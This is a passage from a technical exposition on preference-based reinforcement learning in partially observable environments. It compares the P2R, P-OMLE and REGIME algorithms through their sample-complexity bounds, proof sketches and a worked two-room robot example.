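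The first term in the episode bound is the number of episodes needed to learn the dynamics, as with known rewards. The second term, due to the unknown utility, grows only as $1/\varepsilon$. For POMDPs, $\ln|\Theta|$ would be infinite because transition probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, but Wang and colleagues note that a bracketing number, the count of models up to a small error, can replace $|\Theta|$.

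The table compares the three base algorithms. UCBVI-BF and GOLF are existing algorithms that use a reward at each step, so the evaluator compares single pairs in those two rows. The Bellman-eluder dimension $d_{BE}$ measures how hard it is to learn a class $\mathcal Q$ of value functions. It is small for reactive POMDPs, in which the optimal value depends only on the latest observation and action.

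| Base algorithm | Environments | Label tolerance | Episodes | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI-BF | Finite, visible states | $\varepsilon/H$ | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^2S^2A^2/(\kappa^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| GOLF | Small $d_{BE}$, including reactive POMDPs | $\varepsilon$ divided by a polynomial in $d_{BE}$ and $H$ | $d_{BE}H^4\ln\lvert\mathcal Q\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ | $d_{BE}\,d^2H^2/(\kappa^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
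| OMLE with labels | Generalized eluder-type condition, including observable and decodable POMDPs | $\varepsilon/\sqrt{d_{\mathcal F}}$ | Proposition 7 | $d_{\mathcal F}\,d^2/(\kappa^2\varepsilon^2)$ |

### What this gives for observable and decodable POMDPs

Proposition 7 applies to any environment that satisfies the condition. Liu and colleagues prove separately, in *Optimistic MLE*, that observable and decodable POMDPs satisfy it. For one-step observable POMDPs, the number of exploration policies $|\Pi_{\exp}|$ is 1, and $d_\Theta$ is polynomial in $S$, $A$, $H$ and $1/\alpha$. For $m$-step decodable POMDPs, $|\Pi_{\exp}|=A^m$, and $d_\Theta$ is polynomial in $A^m$, $H$ and the rank of the transition matrices.

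For one-step weakly revealing POMDPs, a more explicit bound follows from the regret theorem in the 2022 paper *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*. Inserting that theorem into the analysis of OMLE with labels gives, up to logarithms and powers of $H$,

$$\frac{S^4A^2O^2(S^2A+SO)}{\alpha^4\varepsilon^2}+\frac{d_{\mathcal F}}{\varepsilon}\ \text{episodes and}\quad\frac{d_{\mathcal F}\,d^2}{\kappa^2\varepsilon^2}\ \text{comparisons.}$$

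This combination comes from substitution and is not a theorem in either paper. The revealing constant $\alpha$ affects only the number of episodes, and the slope constant $\kappa$ affects only the number of comparisons, so a worse sensor requires more episodes but no more comparisons from the evaluator.

The separation is less complete for the number of observations $O$, because the comparison bound for additive utilities grows as $(HOA)^3$. With ten observations, ten actions and ten steps, this factor is a billion. For a general utility class, the added constants can also make the bound grow faster in $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon_0$ of order $\varepsilon/\sqrt{d_{\mathcal F}}$, the earlier bound on the constants' effect gives about $H^2d_{\mathcal F}^5/(\kappa^2\varepsilon^4)$ comparisons, so halving $\varepsilon$ could multiply the number of comparisons by 16 instead of 4.

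Wang and colleagues attribute the cubic growth to P2R treating the base algorithm as a black box. Each label must be accurate by itself, even though the base algorithm could average out errors over many episodes. Their other algorithm, P-OMLE, fits the utility directly to the comparisons, without labels.

### Asking the same question many times

The bound on label error assumes that the $m$ answers about a pair are independent. A person who sees the same two robot logs again will probably remember the first answer and repeat it. If all answers agree, the win frequency is 0 or 1, and inverting the link gives the smallest or largest possible label, however small the true difference is. The plausible set may then exclude the true utility, and later labels can be wrong even for trajectories the evaluator never saw.

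Even a weak correlation between answers matters when there are this many. If any two answers about a pair have a correlation of 0.01, the average of 800,000 answers is about as accurate as the average of 100 independent ones. For two equally good trajectories, the average has a standard error of 0.05. The logistic link has a slope of at most 1/4, so inverting it turns this into a label error of about 0.2. In the example, the proof requires an error of at most 0.0014.

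Asking a different person each time makes independence more plausible. The link function must then describe how opinions vary across the population, instead of how often one person changes their mind.

Wang and colleagues also consider evaluators who rank $K$ trajectories at once. They use the Plackett-Luce model, in which the evaluator picks $\tau$ as the best trajectory with probability proportional to $e^{\eta u(\tau)}$, where $\eta$ is a constant, then picks from the remaining trajectories in the same way until all are ranked. In this model, the outcomes for pairs with no trajectory in common are independent. A list with $K/2$ copies of $\tau$ and $K/2$ copies of $\tau_0$ therefore gives $K/2$ independent comparisons. With $K=10$, the example needs 3.2 million rankings instead of 16 million comparisons. In general, the number of queries falls by a factor of order $\min\{K,m\}$.

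They suggest this gain may be an artifact of the model, because a person is unlikely to rank identical copies independently. The same doubt applies to P2R's pairwise comparisons, where the evaluator answers the same question repeatedly instead of ranking all the copies in one list.

### Labelling every episode

A simpler method would consult the evaluator about every episode. It would need no more episodes than P2R, but the number of comparisons would grow with $C$. In the example, measuring one label to within 0.05 takes about $1/(\kappa^2g^2)=40{,}000$ comparisons, so a million episodes would take 40 billion. P2R measures at most $d$ labels, but measures each about $\sqrt d$ times more accurately, so it needs fewer comparisons once the number of episodes exceeds about $d^2$, which is 400 here. Training also pauses for the evaluator at most 20 times instead of after every episode.

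Using a single answer per episode as the reward would avoid repetition but change the objective. The learner would maximize its probability of beating $\tau_0$, which can favour a safe policy over one with higher expected utility, as in the example by Xu and colleagues.

### Learning the utility before the policy

Another approach is to learn the whole utility first and then run a reward-based algorithm on it. Wang and colleagues object that, without a good existing dataset, collecting informative trajectories for this is at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* nevertheless gives a four-stage algorithm, REGIME, for this approach in environments with visible states and utilities linear in known features.

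1. It explores without rewards or comparisons until it has an estimated model of the dynamics that is accurate, on average, under every policy.
2. In this model, it computes the expected features $\hat\phi(\pi)$ of each policy and selects $N$ pairs of policies. Each new pair maximizes $\|\hat\phi(\pi)-\hat\phi(\pi')\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, where the matrix $\Sigma$ summarizes the feature differences of the pairs selected so far. This norm is large for differences that earlier pairs hardly covered.
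3. It runs both policies of each pair for one episode, and the evaluator compares the two trajectories once.
4. It fits the utility to all answers by maximum likelihood and returns the policy with the highest estimated utility in the model.

REGIME can send all its questions to evaluators in a single batch, and several people can answer in parallel. It doesn't need any pair of episodes to be compared twice, so it avoids P2R's problem with repeated answers. The same exploratory trajectories can also be used to learn other utilities, as long as these are linear in the same features.

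With $d$ features per step, the paper's Theorem 1 requires a number of comparisons of order

$$\frac{H^5d^2}{\kappa^2\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithms and factors for the lengths of the feature and parameter vectors. The paper writes $\kappa$ for the inverse of the slope constant. Like the P2R bound, this one doesn't depend on the number of states. OMLE with P2R needs about $d^3/(\kappa^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons for a linear utility with $d$ features in total. In the example, a label tolerance of 0.05 corresponds to $\varepsilon\approx0.22$, for which $d^2/(\kappa^2\varepsilon^2)$ is 800,000 instead of 16 million. This comparison ignores the factor $H^5$ and the different ways of counting features, so it shows only how the bounds scale with $d$.

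REGIME also wastes some comparisons because it selects policies rather than trajectories. Suppose the robot's utility depends only on the last reading, and REGIME pairs the best policy for ending bright with the best policy for ending dark. Each succeeds about 74% of the time, so the two logs end with the same reading in about 39% of the pairs. The evaluator's answer is then a random 50/50 choice that gives no information about the utility. P2R labels a trajectory after it has been sampled, so it would skip these comparisons.

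The objection about exploration is partly correct. In finite environments with visible states, REGIME needs on the order of $(S^2Ad+d^2/\kappa^2)/\varepsilon^2$ trajectory pairs, omitting factors of $H$. The first term comes from exploring without rewards. UCBVI-BF with P2R needs about $SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, although its evaluator compares single state-action pairs. With 100 states and 20 features, REGIME's exploration term is 2,000 times as large as the UCBVI-BF term. REGIME is therefore attractive when episodes are easy to generate but comparisons are hard to obtain, as with a simulated robot and a human evaluator.

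*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* also has a variant in which the evaluator compares two actions in the same state, assuming the best policy is followed afterwards. Here $\kappa$ depends only on how much one action can change the outcome, not on the full range of utilities, so $1/\kappa^2$ can be far smaller with a logistic link. In a POMDP, the evaluator would have to compare actions given a whole history, for example whether to wait or cross after three dark readings. The learner would also need known features in which the advantages of actions are linear for every history, which is a stronger assumption than a linear utility.

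Extending the main version of REGIME to POMDPs requires fewer changes. The algorithm uses its model only to predict expected features, so the model's trajectory distribution only has to be close to the true one in total variation under every policy. Theorem 1 also doesn't depend on the size of the policy class, which is huge when policies can depend on history, as they do in a POMDP. The reward-free version of OMLE by Liu and colleagues is a natural candidate for the first stage in POMDPs that satisfy its stronger structural condition. With this combination, the comparison bound should still not depend on $S$ or $\alpha$ for utilities linear in features of observations and actions. Neither paper proves this, and a full proof would have to account for how the model's errors affect the choice of policy pairs and the final planning step.

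## Learning the dynamics and the utility together

Preference-based OMLE (P-OMLE), Wang and colleagues' second algorithm, works without reward labels. It keeps OMLE's likelihood test for the dynamics and adds one for the utility, which it applies directly to the evaluator's answers.

### One round of P-OMLE

The learner starts with a class $\Theta$ of models, a class $\mathcal F$ of utilities with values between 0 and $H$, and a likelihood margin for each class, $\beta_\Theta$ and $\beta_{\mathcal F}$. It runs an arbitrary policy for one episode and stores the result as the reference trajectory $\tau^0$. The symbol $V^\pi_{u,\theta}$ denotes the value of policy $\pi$ under utility $u$ and dynamics $\theta$. Round $t$ then has four steps.

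1. Among all policies, plausible utilities and plausible models, the learner picks the combination $(\pi^t,u^t,\theta^t)$ with the largest predicted advantage over the reference, $V^\pi_{u,\theta}-u(\tau^0)$.
2. It runs $\pi^t$ for one episode, and the evaluator compares the resulting trajectory $\tau^t$ with $\tau^0$ once.
3. It runs each policy in the exploration policy set $\Pi_{\exp}(\pi^t)$ for one episode and adds the trajectories to its data on the dynamics.
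4. It keeps every model whose log-likelihood on the data from step 3 is within $\beta_\Theta$ of the best, and every utility whose log-likelihood on the answers from step 2 is within $\beta_{\mathcal F}$ of the best.

Suppose the two-room robot knows that its utility depends only on the last reading and lies between 0 and 1, but not which reading is better. If the reference trajectory ends dark, the predicted advantage is largest, at 1, when the model has a perfect sensor and the utility is 1 for bright and 0 for dark. The robot therefore tries to finish bright. If the reference ends bright, the robot tries to finish dark, because only a dark ending could have higher utility. Measuring the advantage against a reference thus makes the learner try outcomes that differ from the reference.

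With the logistic link, a utility that rates a dark ending 1 above a bright one loses an average of 0.46 in log-likelihood, relative to the true utility, each time the two endings are compared. With $\beta_{\mathcal F}=10$, the robot rules it out after about 22 such comparisons. A utility that is indifferent between the endings loses only 0.11 per comparison, so ruling it out takes about 90. The robot learns nothing about the utility from comparing two logs with the same ending, because both answers are equally likely under every plausible utility.

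### Theorem 8 and its proof

The guarantee for P-OMLE, Theorem 8 of Wang and colleagues, assumes that $\Theta$ and $\mathcal F$ contain the true dynamics $\theta^\star$ and the true utility $u^\star$. The learner knows the link function, whose slope is at least $\kappa$ between $-H$ and $H$, and the environment satisfies the generalized eluder-type condition with some function $\xi$. The margins are $\beta_\Theta=c\ln(|\Theta|T/\delta)$ and $\beta_{\mathcal F}=c\ln(|\mathcal F|T/\delta)$ for a constant $c$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

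$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V^\star-V^{\pi^t}\big)\;\le\;2H\,\xi\big(d_\Theta,T,c'\beta_\Theta,|\Pi_{\exp}|\big)+O\!\left(\frac{H}{\kappa}\sqrt{d\,T\,\beta_{\mathcal F}}\right),$$

where $c'$ is another constant and $d$ is again the eluder dimension of the utility class with constants added, here at scale $1/\sqrt T$. The printed theorem has $|\mathcal M|$, a symbol the paper uses for a class of preference functions, in the margin for the dynamics. The proof needs the size of the dynamics class there.

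The proof begins with optimism. With high probability, both margins are wide enough to keep $\theta^\star$ and $u^\star$ plausible in every round. The learner could therefore have picked the true pair together with the best policy, so the combination it did pick promises at least as large an advantage:

$$V^\star-u^\star(\tau^0)\;\le\;V^{\pi^t}_{u^t,\theta^t}-u^t(\tau^0).$$

The next step subtracts the true advantage of $\pi^t$ from both sides. It then adds and subtracts $V^{\pi^t}_{u^t,\theta^\star}$, the value that $\pi^t$ would have in the real environment if the learner's guess about the utility were right. This splits the shortfall into two errors:

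$$V^\star-V^{\pi^t}\le\underbrace{V^{\pi^t}_{u^t,\theta^t}-V^{\pi^t}_{u^t,\theta^\star}}_{\text{error in the dynamics}}+\underbrace{\big(V^{\pi^t}_{u^t,\theta^\star}-u^t(\tau^0)\big)-\big(V^{\pi^t}_{u^\star,\theta^\star}-u^\star(\tau^0)\big)}_{\text{error in the utility}}.$$

Suppose the robot's class also contains utilities that put bright 2 above dark, while the true difference is 1. Early on, the robot assumes a perfect sensor and a difference of 2, and it crosses only if the third reading is dark, so it expects an advantage of 2 over the reference, which ends dark. In the real environment it finishes bright 68% of the time, for an advantage of 1.36 under the assumed utility and 0.68 under the true one. The error from the dynamics is 2 − 1.36 = 0.64, and the error from the utility is 1.36 − 0.68 = 0.68. Their sum, 1.32, is far above the actual shortfall of about 0.058, but it shrinks as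 the tests rule out both mistakes.

OMLE's argument for ordinary rewards also bounds the error in the dynamics. This error is at most $H$ times the total variation distance between the trajectory distributions of $\theta^t$ and $\theta^\star$ under $\pi^t$, and the sum of these distances is at most $\xi$.

To bound the error in the utility, define

$$e_t(\tau)=\big[u^t(\tau)-u^t(\tau^0)\big]-\big[u^\star(\tau)-u^\star(\tau^0)\big].$$

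The error in round $t$ is the average of $e_t(\tau)$ over the trajectories that $\pi^t$ produces in the real environment. The learner chose $u^t$ before it ran $\pi^t$, so $\tau^t$ is a fresh sample from this distribution. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality limits how far a sum of such samples can stray from the sum of their averages, which gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb E\big[e_t(\tau)\big]\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^T|e_t(\tau^t)|+O\big(H\sqrt{T\ln(1/\delta)}\big).$$

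The evaluator's answers limit $e_t$ on earlier trajectories. Each answer is a biased coin flip, and the total variation distance between two coin flips is the difference between their probabilities. The likelihood lemma for trajectories therefore also works for answers:

$$\sum_{i<t}\Big[\sigma\big(u^t(\tau^i)-u^t(\tau^0)\big)-\sigma\big(u^\star(\tau^i)-u^\star(\tau^0)\big)\Big]^2\le O(\beta_{\mathcal F}).$$

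Since the link has slope at least $\kappa$, an error in the utility difference is at most $1/\kappa$ times the resulting error in the probability. Therefore $\sum_{i<t}e_t(\tau^i)^2\le O(\beta_{\mathcal F}/\kappa^2)$.

This bound concerns old trajectories, whereas the shortfall depends on the new one, $\tau^t$. The eluder dimension closes the gap, because a utility that fits the old trajectories can be badly wrong on a new one only a limited number of times. The standard lemma gives

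$$\sum_{t=1}^T|e_t(\tau^t)|\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{d\,T\,\beta_{\mathcal F}}}{\kappa}+H\min\{d,T\}+\sqrt T\right).$$

The functions in $e_t$ are utilities shifted by a constant, so $d$ refers to the class with constants added. Adding the bounds on the two errors proves the theorem.

Theorem 8 multiplies the utility term by $H$, which absorbs the smaller terms, but this factor is unnecessary. The link rises by at most 1 between $-H$ and $H$, so its smallest slope there, $\kappa$, is at most $1/(2H)$, and $H\le1/(2\kappa)$. Every term that contains $H$ is therefore at most of order $\sqrt{dT\beta_{\mathcal F}}/\kappa$. Wang and colleagues do not state this sharper bound, but it follows from their proof and matters for the comparison with P2R.

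### The two costs add

Like OMLE, P-OMLE outputs a random mixture of $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^T$, so their average shortfall must be at most $\varepsilon$. If $\xi$ has its usual square-root form, Theorem 8 requires

$$T=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^2d_\Theta|\Pi_{\exp}|\ln|\Theta|}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{H^2d\ln|\mathcal F|}{\kappa^2\varepsilon^2}\right)\ \text{rounds.}$$

The sample requirements for learning the dynamics and the utility add because the proof uses the intermediate value $V^{\pi^t}_{u^t,\theta^\star}$. This value isolates the error in the utility on trajectories from the real environment, so a wrong model can't enlarge that error. The error in the dynamics depends on the utility only through the utility's range. A proof that treated each pair of a model and a utility as one large model could have produced products such as $d_\Theta\ln|\mathcal F|$.

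Each round takes one comparison and $|\Pi_{\exp}|+1$ episodes. The formula for $T$ is therefore also the bound on comparisons, and the number of episodes is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^2d_\Theta|\Pi_{\exp}|^2\ln|\Theta|}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{H^2|\Pi_{\exp}|\,d\ln|\mathcal F|}{\kappa^2\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

Wang and colleagues give a single bound for both the number of episodes and the number of comparisons. Its dynamics term has a factor of $|\Pi_{\exp}|^2$, and its utility term does not. By the count above, this bound overstates the number of comparisons when the exploration policy set is large, and it omits episodes that the learner runs while it is still learning the utility. For decodable POMDPs, where the set can contain more than $A^m$ policies, hidden states thus multiply the number of episodes needed to learn the utility, but not the number of comparisons.

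When rounds are expensive, the learner can collect more answers in each by having the evaluator rank $K/2$ copies each of $\tau^t$ and $\tau^0$, as with P2R. According to Wang and colleagues, the utility term then becomes

$$d\cdot\max\!\left\{\frac{H^2\ln|\mathcal F|}{K\kappa^2\varepsilon^2},\,1\right\}.$$

The gain again assumes that a person ranks identical copies independently.

### An explicit bound for observable POMDPs

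Wang and colleagues describe $d_\Theta$ for POMDPs as polynomial but do not give the exponents. The OMLE papers give the exponents but assume known rewards. The bounds in this part combine these results by substitution, and none of the papers states them as theorems.

The setting is a one-step $\alpha$-observable POMDP with finitely many states, actions and observations. The utility is additive, with a score between 0 and 1 for each observation-action pair at each step.

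In *Optimistic MLE*, Liu and colleagues prove that a $\gamma$-well-conditioned PSR of rank $r$ satisfies the eluder-type condition with

$$d_\Theta=\left(\frac{r\,n\,A^2}{\gamma^2}\right)^2\mathrm{poly}(H),$$

where $n$ is the number of action sequences among the core tests. For one-step observable POMDPs, $r\le S$ and $\gamma$ is of order $\alpha/S$. A single observation is informative by itself, so the only core action sequence is the empty one, and $n=1$. This gives $d_\Theta=S^6A^4/\alpha^4$, up to powers of $H$. The logarithm of the bracketing number, which takes the place of $\ln|\Theta|$, is of order $H(S^2A+SO)$, up to logarithmic factors.

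The utility class has $HOA$ unknown scores, so $d$ is of order $HOA$, up to logarithmic factors. The class is again infinite, but for the logistic link a finite grid is enough. Rounding every score to the nearest multiple of $1/(HT)$ changes a utility by at most $1/(2T)$ and a difference between two utilities by at most $1/T$. The logarithm of the logistic function has slope at most 1, so the log-likelihood of all $T$ answers changes by at most 1, which is negligible next to $\beta_{\mathcal F}$. The grid contains $(HT+1)^{HOA}$ utilities, so the logarithm of its size is $HOA\ln(HT+1)$.

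With these values, the number of rounds, and so of comparisons, is at most of order

$$\frac{S^6A^4(S^2A+SO)}{\alpha^4\varepsilon^2}\,\mathrm{poly}(H)+\frac{H^4O^2A^2}{\kappa^2\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The exploration policy set in *Optimistic MLE* contains $H-1$ policies here, so each round takes $H$ episodes. Without the unnecessary factor in Theorem 8, the utility term has $H^2$ instead of $H^4$.

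Halving $\alpha$ multiplies the dynamics term by 16 and does not change the utility term. Halving $\kappa$ multiplies only the utility term, by 4. The utility term grows as $O^2$ and the dynamics term grows at most linearly in $O$, so a sensor with very many readings can make the utility harder to learn than the dynamics.

For the robot with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the dynamics term is about 9.5 million before powers of $H$. If the robot considers all additive utilities, which have a range of 4, the sharper utility term is about 82 million, mostly because the logistic link is so flat at a difference of 4. If the robot knows that the whole utility lies between 0 and 1, this term falls to about 660,000.

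When there are infinitely many observations, the method still works, but it needs a smaller utility class than a table of scores. For sensors with Gaussian noise that meet the conditions given earlier, Liu and colleagues show that $S^2A+SG+Gq$ replaces $S^2A+SO$, up to logarithms and powers of $H$, where $G$ is the number of Gaussians and $q$ is their dimension. If the utility is also linear in $d$ known features of the trajectory, the utility term is of order $H^2d^2/(\kappa^2\varepsilon^2)$, and neither it nor the dynamics term depends on $O$.

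For nonlinear utilities, the earlier bound on the effect of added constants lets $d$ grow as $1/\varepsilon$, so the utility term may grow as $1/\varepsilon^3$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

### When the theorem bounds regret

Like the guarantee for ordinary OMLE, Theorem 8 bounds only the total shortfall of the optimistic policies $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^T$. It therefore bounds the regret, up to a constant factor, only if the algorithm explores with $\pi^t$ alone.

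Wang and colleagues list one-step observable POMDPs as a case with a single exploration policy and refer to *Optimistic MLE*. However, the general construction there follows the optimistic policy for part of the episode and then takes random actions, even in the one-step case. The result that does support the claim comes from *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, in which Liu and colleagues run only the optimistic policy in one-step weakly revealing POMDPs. Putting their bound into Theorem 8, with an additive utility, gives regret of order

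$$\left(\frac{S^2AO}{\alpha^2}\sqrt{S^2A+SO}\;\mathrm{poly}(H)+\frac{H^2OA}{\kappa}\right)\sqrt T,$$

up to logarithms. Here $\alpha$ is the smallest singular value of the emission matrix. For the observability constant, the conversion between the two adds a factor of order $O$ to the dynamics term.

P-OMLE as written runs $\pi^t$ twice per round in this case, once for the comparison and once for the dynamics. It could use the same trajectory for both, because the likelihood of a trajectory and an answer is the product of a factor for the dynamics and a factor for the utility. The stored reference takes only one episode to collect, so it adds almost nothing to the regret.

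In multi-step classes, the learner needs random actions to collect information, and it keeps losing value by taking them. If the two-room robot used the two-step version of OMLE, each round would include three exploration policies that choose the last relevant command at random. Each of these policies finishes in either room with equal probability, so its value is 0.5, about 0.238 below the optimal value. The robot would therefore lose at least 0.71 per round for as long as it ran the algorithm, even after its optimistic policy had become optimal.

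The table lists how many exploration policies each class requires and how many rounds it takes to learn the dynamics, using the substitutions described above. Here $N = S^2A+SO$, and the table omits logarithms and powers of $H$. The last column shows how regret grows with $T$, now the number of episodes, as implied by each analysis.

| Class | Exploration policies per round | Rounds for the dynamics | Regret |
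|---|---|---|---|
| One-step $\alpha$-weakly revealing | 1 | $S^4A^2O^2N/(\alpha^4\varepsilon^2)$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| One-step $\alpha$-observable, analysed as a PSR | $H-1$ | $S^6A^4N/(\alpha^4\varepsilon^2)$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| $m$-step $\alpha$-weakly revealing, $m\ge2$ | $H-m+1$ | $S^4A^{6m-4}N/(\alpha^4\varepsilon^2)$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| $m$-step decodable, rank $r$ | at most $(H-1)A^m$ | $r^2A^{3m+4}N/\varepsilon^2$ | $T^{2/3}$ |

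As with ordinary rewards, the learner gets regret of order $T^{2/3}$ by exploring first and then committing to the policy it has found. If P-OMLE needs $C/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $C$ now also includes the utility term, exploration lasts about $C^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ episodes.

Committing early also limits the number of comparisons. With $C=1$ and a million episodes, the learner stops collecting comparisons after about 10,000 episodes, while a learner with regret of order $\sqrt T$ keeps collecting them until the end. The regret exponent can depend on the algorithm as well as the class. OOM-UCB, an earlier method for one-step weakly revealing POMDPs, had only a $T^{2/3}$ guarantee because it was not designed to keep regret low while exploring. Liu and colleagues improved this to $\sqrt T$ with OMLE.

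Both exponents match the lower bounds of Chen and colleagues, which also hold for comparisons if the reward in the hard problem is a fixed function of the trajectory. The other factors don't match. In the one-step case, the regret bound above grows as $1/\alpha^2$ and the lower bound as $1/\alpha$. Chen and colleagues also prove an upper bound for ordinary rewards that grows as $1/\alpha$, so the extra factor probably comes from the older analysis. Their upper bound would have to be put in the form of the function $\xi$ before it could be used in Theorem 8. Their lower bounds are for rewards and don't contain $\kappa$ or $d$, so they don't show how much of the utility term is necessary.

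### P2R and P-OMLE compared

The two ways of using OMLE differ mainly in their queries to the evaluator. P2R queries a few pairs of trajectories many times, while P-OMLE makes one query about a new trajectory in every round. The table omits logarithms and uses the sharper version of the utility term for P-OMLE. Both methods have the same dynamics term in their episode bounds, $H^2d_\Theta|\Pi_{\exp}|^2\ln|\Theta|/\varepsilon^2$.

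| | OMLE with P2R | P-OMLE |
|---|---|---|
| Further episodes for the utility | $Hd_{\mathcal F}\lvert\Pi_{\exp}\rvert/\varepsilon$ | $\lvert\Pi_{\exp}\rvert\,d\ln\lvert\mathcal F\rvert/(\kappa^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Comparisons | $d_{\mathcal F}\,d^2/(\kappa^2\varepsilon^2)$ | $H^2d_\Theta\lvert\Pi_{\exp}\rvert\ln\lvert\Theta\rvert/\varepsilon^2+d\ln\lvert\mathcal F\rvert/(\kappa^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
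| Comparisons for the utility, if linear in $d$ features | $d^3/(\kappa^2\varepsilon^2)$ | $d^2/(\kappa^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Comparisons per trajectory | many for at most $d$ trajectories, none for the rest | one in each round |
| Batches of feedback | at most $d$ | one per round |

Wang and colleagues describe the improvement as a change from cubic to linear dependence on the eluder dimension. For linear utilities, $\ln|\mathcal F|$ is of order $d$, so the change is from cubic to quadratic. With the factor of $H^2$ in the printed theorem, P-OMLE's utility term would be smaller than P2R's bound only when $d$ exceeds $H^2$.

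They also call the two episode bounds "basically the same", which is true when the dynamics are harder to learn than the utility. However, $\kappa$ appears in P-OMLE's episode bound but not in P2R's, because P-OMLE has to run a new episode for each answer. With a logistic link and large utility differences, P2R needs a huge number of answers, while P-OMLE may need a huge number of episodes as well.

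In the earlier example with $d=20$, ignoring constants and logarithms, P2R needs 16 million comparisons and the utility term of P-OMLE is 800,000. If learning the dynamics takes a million rounds, P-OMLE needs about 1.8 million comparisons, far fewer than P2R. If the sensor is poor and learning the dynamics takes 100 million rounds, P-OMLE uses more than 100 million comparisons, while P2R still needs 16 million. Most of P-OMLE's comparisons in that case come after it has learned the utility well enough.

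P-OMLE relies less than P2R on independent answers to repeated questions. Its evaluator compares the same reference with a trajectory that is usually new, so remembering earlier answers is less of a problem. However, the evaluator has to be available throughout training, because the learner needs each answer before it can choose the next policy. P-OMLE also keeps P2R's fixed reference, so its comparisons can still fall on the flat part of the logistic link.

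A learner could avoid most unnecessary questions by running P-OMLE with P2R's rule for when to ask. It would skip the comparison whenever all plausible utilities agree on the difference between $\tau^t$ and $\tau^0$ to within $\varepsilon/4$. Skipped comparisons then add at most $\varepsilon/4$ to the average shortfall. When the learner asks, two plausible utilities disagree about the new trajectory even though both fit the earlier answers, and this can happen only about $d\ln|\mathcal F|/(\kappa^2\varepsilon^2)$ times. The dynamics no longer affect the number of comparisons, which stays near 800,000 in the example even if learning the dynamics takes 100 million rounds. This bound follows from the standard eluder argument but is not a theorem of Wang and colleagues.

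## Utilities that depend on the environment's hidden state

The guarantees so far assume that the utility depends only on observations and actions, but people often care about the state itself. Someone judging the two-room robot may want it to finish in the kitchen, whatever its light sensor reads. Suppose the utility $u$ is the sum of scores $r_h(s_h,a_h)$ between 0 and 1, one for each step $h$, where $s_h$ is the hidden state and $a_h$ is the action. A policy's value is still its expected utility, and the policy still has only observations to act on.

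The information that comparisons provide about a utility that depends on the hidden state varies with what the evaluator sees. The evaluator may see the same log as the learner, observe the states directly, or see less than the learner.

### An evaluator who reads the same log

An evaluator who sees only the log $\tau$ can at best judge it by its expected utility,

$$\bar u(\tau)=\mathbb E[u\mid\tau]=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s}\mathbb P(s_h=s\mid\tau)\,r_h(s,a_h).$$

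This is linear in the $SAH$ unknown scores. The feature for the score $r_h(s,a)$ is the posterior probability of state $s$ at step $h$ if the log contains action $a$ at that step, and zero otherwise. The robot has 16 such features.

Replacing $u$ with $\bar u$ doesn't change the value of any policy. The joint probability of a state sequence and a log is $\pi(\tau)$, the product of the policy's action probabilities, times a factor that depends only on the environment. Conditioning on the log cancels $\pi(\tau)$, so the posterior over state sequences is the same for every policy, and averaging $\bar u$ over a policy's logs gives that policy's value. If the link applies to $\bar u(\tau)-\bar u(\tau')$, the problem has the same form as before. With known dynamics, the utility term of P-OMLE would then hold with an eluder dimension of order $SAH$, up to logarithms. This is a deduction from the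 definitions, not a theorem in any of the papers.

As with utilities that depend only on the log, comparisons may leave some scores undetermined, but this doesn't affect the choice of policy.

The features depend on the dynamics, which the learner doesn't know. Suppose the robot's sensor is right 80% of the time, the evaluator knows this, and the kitchen is worth $\Delta$ more than the workshop. If each log contains one reading, the expected utility of a bright log is $0.6\Delta$ higher than that of a dark one. A learner that assumes the sensor is right 90% of the time expects this difference to be 0.8 times the gap between the rooms, so it infers from the same answers that the gap is $0.75\Delta$. More comparisons make it more certain of this wrong estimate. The error also affects its predictions for other logs. For a waiting robot, three bright readings are worth $0.97\Delta$ more than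 three dark ones, but the learner predicts $0.75\Delta$.

The learner could instead use as candidate utilities all the functions $\bar u$ that a candidate model and a table of scores can produce. These are functions of the log, so the theorem on P-OMLE by Wang and colleagues formally covers them, but their eluder dimension can be exponential even when the POMDP is weakly revealing. One example is the modified combination lock when every observation, including the last, shows the state with probability $\alpha$ and is blank otherwise, and the utility is 1 if the final state is good. For a log with only blanks, the expected utility is 1 if the actions match the secret sequence and 0 otherwise. Knowing its value on some blank logs therefore gives almost no help in predicting its value on the next, and the eluder dimension is at least $A^{H-1}-1$.

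Blank logs are rare unless $\alpha$ is small, and the learner can find the secret from the states it does see. The example therefore blocks this proof, but learning may still be easy. It suggests learning the dynamics first and the scores afterwards, which would require working out how accurate the beliefs must be.

### Rewards learned from imperfect beliefs

Zolnouri and Cayci answer this question for a learner with a fixed, imperfect model of the dynamics. The scores are the same at every step and linear in $d$ known features of the state and action, with an unknown weight vector $\mu^\star$. A table of scores is the special case with one feature per state-action pair. The learner computes its beliefs along each logged trajectory and averages the features over states under these beliefs. It then estimates $\mu^\star$ from the comparisons by maximum likelihood with the logistic link.

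The evaluator in this analysis judges each step by the belief at that step, without using later readings. Suppose the utility is the number of steps the robot spends in the kitchen, and a waiting robot reads dark, bright, bright, bright. After each reading, its belief that it is in the kitchen is 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.94, which adds up to 2.44. An evaluator who reads the whole log knows that the robot never moved, and so assigns a probability of 0.94 to the kitchen at each of the four steps, totaling 3.76. Under every policy, both totals match the true utility on average, because the policy acts only on earlier readings. But the two evaluators can give different answers about particular logs, so a theorem for one doesn't automatically hold for the other.

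#### Assumptions about the dynamics

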